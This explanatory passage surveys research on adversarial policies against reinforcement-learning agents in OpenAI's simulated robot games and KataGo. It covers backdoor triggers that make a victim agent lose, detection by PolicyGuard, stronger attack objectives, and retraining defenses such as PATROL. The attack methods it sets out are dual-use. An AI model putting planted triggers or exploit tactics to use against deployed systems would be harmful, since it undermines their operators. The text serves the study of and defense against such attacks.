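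No maintained port of OpenAI's competition games seems to exist, though there is some support for old MuJoCo code in general. The Farama Foundation maintains Gymnasium, the successor to Gym, and its *Installation* guide for its robotics package includes ways to install mujoco-py. According to Farama Foundation's *Recent Releases of gymnasium-robotics*, the older environments in that package now depend on `mujoco-py-cython3`, which keeps them usable.

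The easiest starting point is probably the Docker image (a snapshot of a complete working system) that CHAI published for its later project. Its tests require a MuJoCo license, probably a leftover from when the simulator was commercial software. The manual setup instructions list MuJoCo "1.13", most likely a typo for 1.31.

Someone porting the games would have to replace the calls to mujoco-py, adapt the environments to Gymnasium and load the old weights into a current neural network library. They would also need to check the physics, because the agents learned to balance in one version of the simulator and could fall more often if another version handles contact slightly differently. A sensible first test would be whether the normal blocker still wins about 47 percent of games against the runner. Without that check, they couldn't rule out that a new attack or defense was exploiting a flaw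 in the port.

### Use in backdoor research

Researchers still use the old agents. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, ICML 2026) uses normal agents from OpenAI's repository to test a method for detecting backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training. The agent plays normally until it encounters the trigger, then behaves as the attacker wants. In these games, the trigger can be a short sequence of moves by the opponent, after which the victim tries to lose as quickly as possible. Gleave and colleagues' attacker, by contrast, does not interfere with the victim's training and has to find an existing weakness.

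PolicyGuard first collects 20,000 episodes of the agent playing in an environment without triggers. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty, to predict each episode's final reward from the sequence of observations and actions. During a later game, the detector scores each step by the model's uncertainty, on the theory that triggered behavior will look unlike anything in the collected episodes.

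The model needs a complete episode, but the detector has to evaluate a step before the game is over. Guo and Huang therefore join the game so far to the endings of many recorded normal episodes. They compute the uncertainty at the current step for each combination and average the middle half of the values.

They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table compares PolicyGuard with two earlier defenses, PolicyCleanse (2023) and SHINE (2024).

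| Game | PolicyGuard | SHINE | PolicyCleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, ants | 0.766 | 0.781 | 0.617 |
| Run to Goal, humanoids | 0.895 | 0.789 | 0.759 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 0.896 | 0.802 | 0.786 |
| Sumo | 0.881 | 0.816 | 0.708 |
| Average | 0.859 | 0.796 | 0.718 |

PolicyGuard did best in every game except Run to Goal with ants, and unlike SHINE, it doesn't require a complete episode. Guo and Huang also tested a cruder backdoor, in which a separate losing policy takes over whenever the trigger appears. PolicyCleanse did no better than guessing on this version, while PolicyGuard averaged 0.878.

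The test used only the first four steps after each trigger. A backdoored robot in these games typically takes at least 10 bad steps to lose, so detection this early would leave time to intervene, though PolicyGuard cannot intervene itself. False alarms could be a problem. In a separate test on two Atari games, the detector wrongly flagged about 10 percent of normal steps, which would mean around 20 false alarms in a 200-step episode.

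Guo and Huang also prove that backdoored steps score higher on average, but the proof assumes that triggered behavior is farther from the normal data than ordinary behavior is. That assumption is most of what they needed to prove, so the measured results are stronger evidence than the theorem.

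## Have later attacks and defenses changed the result?

Later attacks beat the same agents more reliably. Retraining a victim against an adversary protects it from that adversary, but protecting it from new ones has proved much harder.

### Retraining the runner

To defend the runner in You Shall Not Pass, Gleave and colleagues trained it further against the adversary. One copy of the runner faced only the adversary, while another faced either the adversary or the normal blocker, chosen at random at the start of each game. The adversary's win rate fell from 86 percent to about 10 percent against both copies.

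The copy that trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. The copy that trained against both did better, but the normal blocker still won 57 percent of games against it, up from 47 percent against the original runner. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner may rely on cues from its opponent's body that help against a normal blocker but are easy for an adversary to manipulate.

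They then repeated the attack on the retrained runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, but they did so by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the first adversary never touched it.

Gleave and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign, because the defense seems to have forced the adversary to use physical contact instead of confusing the runner. This is some evidence of progress, but PPO keeps whatever winning tactic it finds, so the switch to tripping doesn't rule out a confusing posture that would still work. The new adversaries also beat the original runner, so it could already be tripped before retraining. Tripping is closer to what a blocker is supposed to do, so these wins are weaker evidence about how neural networks handle strange inputs, but they still show that the retrained runners were easy to exploit.

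### Stronger attacks on the same agents

The original attack rewarded the adversary only for winning. Wu, Guo and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2021, also rewarded the adversary for changing what the victim does. They added this term to PPO's objective:

$$L_{ad} = \lVert \hat{a}_v - a_v \rVert_1 - \lVert \hat{o}_v - o_v \rVert_1$$

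Here $a_v$ and $o_v$ are the victim's next action and observation, and $\hat{a}_v$ and $\hat{o}_v$ are what they would be if the adversary had moved differently. The term is large when a small change in the victim's observation causes a large change in its action. The attacker can't inspect the victim's network, so it trains two networks, one to predict the victim's next observation and one to copy the victim's policy. To train them, the attacker has to know what the victim observes and does at each step.

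The term's weight varies during the game. It is higher when the copied policy depends heavily on the inputs that describe the adversary, because the adversary's movements matter most then. Wu and colleagues tested only one of OpenAI's games, You Shall Not Pass. Their adversaries won about 60 percent of games on average over eight training runs, compared with about 50 percent for the original attack. The improvement disappeared with a constant weight, and the win rate fell to about 40 percent with random weights, so the gain seems to come from the timing of the weight changes.

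Gleave and colleagues reported 86 percent for the best of five adversaries, whereas Wu and colleagues' 50 percent is an average over all their runs. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to the choice of initial states. An attacker can keep the best adversary and discard the rest, so 86 percent is a fair measure of how vulnerable the runner is. But a typical run of the original attack may do little better than the normal blocker.

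Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, changed the adversary's goal. They trained it to maximize its own expected reward minus the victim's:

$$\max_{\pi_\alpha}\ \left(V_\alpha - V_\nu\right)$$

In a zero-sum game, maximizing the difference between the adversary's reward and the victim's is equivalent to maximizing the adversary's own reward, but OpenAI's payoffs are not zero-sum. In Sumo, the adversary receives -1,000 for either a draw or a loss, so training it only on its own reward gives it no incentive to draw rather than lose. If it is trained on the difference, a draw is worth 0 and a loss -2,000, which gives it a strong incentive to force draws.

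The method needs a second value network to estimate the victim's future reward from what the adversary observes, and the attacker must know the victim's rewards during training. The method took about 1.4 times as long to run as the original attack. For each game, Guo and colleagues chose the victim that had done best against an adversary from the original attack. Over six runs, their method raised the average win rate by 24 percentage points in You Shall Not Pass, 15 in humanoid Sumo and 8 in Kick and Defend.

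Much of this gain may be in reliability, since a good run of the older attack comes close to the new one. In a separate test in the same paper, an adversary from the new method won 89 percent of games in You Shall Not Pass, and one from the original method won 84 percent. The new adversary's wins also fit the earlier explanation that the runner loses because of what it sees. When Guo and colleagues hid the new adversary from the runner, the runner won 98 percent of games.

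In Sumo with ants, the adversary instead learned to jump to the ground without touching its opponent, which counts as a draw under the original rules. It avoided defeat in about 88 percent of games but hardly ever won. Hiding it from the victim made almost no difference. Guo and colleagues describe the strategy as exploiting an unfair rule, which seems right. Under the rules that Gleave and colleagues used, the player still standing wins, so the same adversary would lose. The result therefore doesn't show that the ants' policies are easier to confuse than the original attack suggested.

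### Predicting the victim's next move

*Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) kept the difference in rewards as the goal and gave the adversary a forecast of the victim's next action. The forecast comes from an imitator, a network that learns to copy the victim while the adversary trains. A second network learns to distinguish the imitator's play from the victim's, and the imitator is trained to make the two harder to distinguish. In the enhanced version, the imitator is also trained to keep the adversary's reward low, so the adversary prepares for a somewhat tougher opponent than the real victim.

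Bui and colleagues also ran the two earlier attacks in the table below, so their results are the best direct comparison. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 games that each opponent won against the original victim, with the combined percentage of wins and draws in parentheses. You Shall Not Pass has no draws. The last column is for the enhanced version.

| Game | Normal opponent | Gleave and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Bui and colleagues |
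|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28 (29) | 48 (49) | 80 (80) | 89 (90) |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38 | 56 | 68 | 67 |
| Sumo, humanoids | 7 (7) | 22 (61) | 36 (77) | 72 (87) |
| Sumo, ants | 39 (56) | 10 (41) | 2 (81) | 3 (80) |

The imitator helped most in humanoid Sumo, where it doubled the win rate of the next best attack. The adversary there learned to kneel on both knees and dodge. In You Shall Not Pass, the imitator made no real difference. Counting draws as successes greatly raises the success rates in Sumo. The original attack goes from 22 to 61 percent with humanoids, and the newer attacks go from almost complete failure to about 80 percent with ants. Win rates from different papers are risky to compare, since the normal blocker's 38 percent here is well below the 47 percent that Gleave and colleagues measured.

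Bui and colleagues then blinded the adversaries by replacing their information about the victim with zeros. In You Shall Not Pass, the normal blocker's win rate fell from 38 percent to 1 percent, but the original attack's fell only from 56 to 48 percent, and Guo and colleagues' attack's from 68 to 65 percent. The adversaries from these two attacks seem to have learned a routine that works more or less regardless of what the runner does, which fits the idea that they win through what the runner observes rather than by outmaneuvering it. In humanoid Sumo, the two older attacks won almost no games when blinded, while the enhanced imitation attack still won 66 percent. However, its adversary still received the imitator's forecasts, so it wasn't completely blind.

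### Do stronger adversaries make better training partners?

All three teams also retrained the victims. Wu and colleagues retrained the runner only against their adversary, and it again lost its skill against normal opponents. It beat the adversary more than 95 percent of the time but won only 16 percent of games against a normal blocker. Guo and colleagues used equal numbers of adversarial and normal games, which largely prevented this loss. Their runner won 93 percent of games against the new adversary and 59 percent against a normal blocker, down from 60 percent before retraining.

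Retraining against a stronger adversary also carried over better to other adversaries. In Kick and Defend, the kicker that Guo and colleagues retrained against their own, stronger attack avoided defeat in 68 percent of games against that attack and 66 percent against the original one. A kicker retrained against the original attack avoided defeat in 73 percent of games against that attack but only 35 percent against the stronger one. Bui and colleagues report that their retrained runner also improved against the normal blocker, from 62 to 72 percent.

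These results make retraining look much better than it did in 2019, but the tests are easier than the one the original defense failed. The retrained victims faced adversaries that had already finished training. A real attacker would train a new adversary against the retrained victim, as Gleave and colleagues did.

### Repeating the process

One defense is to keep retraining both sides, as HumanCompatibleAI's later project does in You Shall Not Pass. The adversary and the runner take turns training while the other stays fixed, in bursts that grow exponentially longer. Longer bursts give each side time to learn a thorough response to its opponent instead of a small adjustment. The runner also practices against several adversaries and the normal blocker so that it doesn't forget what it learned earlier. The project's README shows training curves but gives no final win rate against a newly trained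 adversary, so there is little evidence of how well the defense works.

Training the victim and the adversary in turn can, by itself, go on forever. In matching pennies, both players choose heads or tails, and the victim wins if the choices match. If the victim always plays heads, the adversary learns to play tails. The victim then switches to tails, the adversary switches to heads, and the cycle repeats. Neither player ever settles on the safe policy of choosing each side half the time. Longer bursts of training don't help here, because each player already learns the best response every time.

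Training against a varied population of opponents, as Bansal and colleagues had proposed, should help. Czempin and Gleave tested this in Simple Push and Laser Tag, the two small games in which they had also tested the attack. New adversaries needed more training to exploit a victim trained this way, and larger populations gave more protection. Training new adversaries against the victim is a better test than using old ones. But the defense did not rule out an attack, and they did not try it on the humanoid games, where training a population would take far more computation.

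### What PATROL guarantees

In *PATROL*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) claimed a defense with a mathematical guarantee. Guo and Wu had also led the two attacks from 2021. Their new method is meant to find a Nash equilibrium. It trains several policies for each player (two in the main experiments). In every round, it finds the opponent in the population that does best against each policy, then trains the policy against that opponent with PPO instead of against a random old version. At the end, it keeps the strongest policy for each player.

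The theorem concerns the final pair, $\pi_1^*$ and $\pi_2^*$. With $V$ as the first player's expected total reward, it states that for every other policy $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$,

$$V(\pi_1, \pi_2^*) - \varepsilon \ \le\ V(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*) \ \le\ V(\pi_1^*, \pi_2) + \varepsilon$$

The right half protects against adversaries, because it means no opponent can push the first player's reward more than $\varepsilon$ below what it gets against its own training partner. The error $\varepsilon$ comes from estimating $V$ with a neural network, and it shrinks as the network learns from more games. The theorem assumes a zero-sum game, bounded rewards, a smooth and differentiable value function, and a limit on the learning rate. OpenAI's original payoffs violate the zero-sum assumption.

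The guarantee doesn't ensure any particular win rate, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, so a policy can be as robust as the game allows and still lose most of the time. Their runner won only 24 percent of games against their own blocker. If that pair is at an equilibrium, the theorem means roughly that no other blocker can win much more than 76 percent of games against that runner.

There is also a doubtful step in the proof. To show that each update brings a policy closer to the equilibrium, Guo and colleagues use the inequality

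$$\langle g_i,\ \pi_i - \pi_* \rangle \ \le\ V(\pi_i, \pi_v) - V(\pi_*, \pi_v)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the first player's current policy, $\pi_*$ its equilibrium policy, $\pi_v$ the opponent it is practicing against and $g_i$ the slope of $V$ at $\pi_i$. This holds if $V$ is concave in the player's policy, like a hill with a single summit. It can fail if there are several peaks. Guo and colleagues derive it from a condition on single small updates, but the equilibrium may be far away, and they claim the theorem for value functions that aren't concave. So it seems safer to judge PATROL by its experiments than by its guarantee.

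Those experiments are fairly strong. They cover You Shall Not Pass, Kick and Defend, both versions of Sumo, Pong and StarCraft II. Guo and colleagues trained new adversaries against each finished agent, using both the original attack and the one that rewards changes in the victim's actions. On average, these adversaries won less often against PATROL's agents than against self-play agents, though the difference was small in Sumo with ants. Against PATROL's agents, they also never did better on average than the agent's own training partner, as one would expect near an equilibrium. The original attack did better than the training partner against self-play agents.

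This is the best evidence so far that training can remove the weakness in these games. But it depends on the attacks Guo and colleagues tested, which did not include the imitation attack.

### Were the victims simply weak?

PATROL's results also support an objection to the original finding. The table shows how often each runner won in You Shall Not Pass. Guo and colleagues trained the self-play agents themselves.

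| Runner | Against PATROL's blocker | Against the self-play blocker |
|---|---|---|
| PATROL | 24% | 42% |
| Self-play | 14% | 18% |
| OpenAI's zoo agent | 13% | 28% |

PATROL's blocker had not trained against OpenAI's runner, yet it won 87 percent of their games, about the same share as the adversary that lies on the floor. Even the ordinary self-play blocker won 72 percent. OpenAI's runner was therefore weak against unfamiliar opponents in general, and a much stronger agent might not have the same kind of flaw.

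The best evidence on later attacks and defenses comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The adversaries won more than 97 percent of games, although amateurs could beat them. Their main tactic was luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, which a strong human player learned to do without a computer. The adversaries had more access than those in the robot games, because they could query KataGo's network while planning their moves. Still, KataGo's great skill against ordinary opponents did not protect it from them. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses: practice on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of adversarial training and a different type of network.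 Some of the defenses stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with new versions of the ring tactic.
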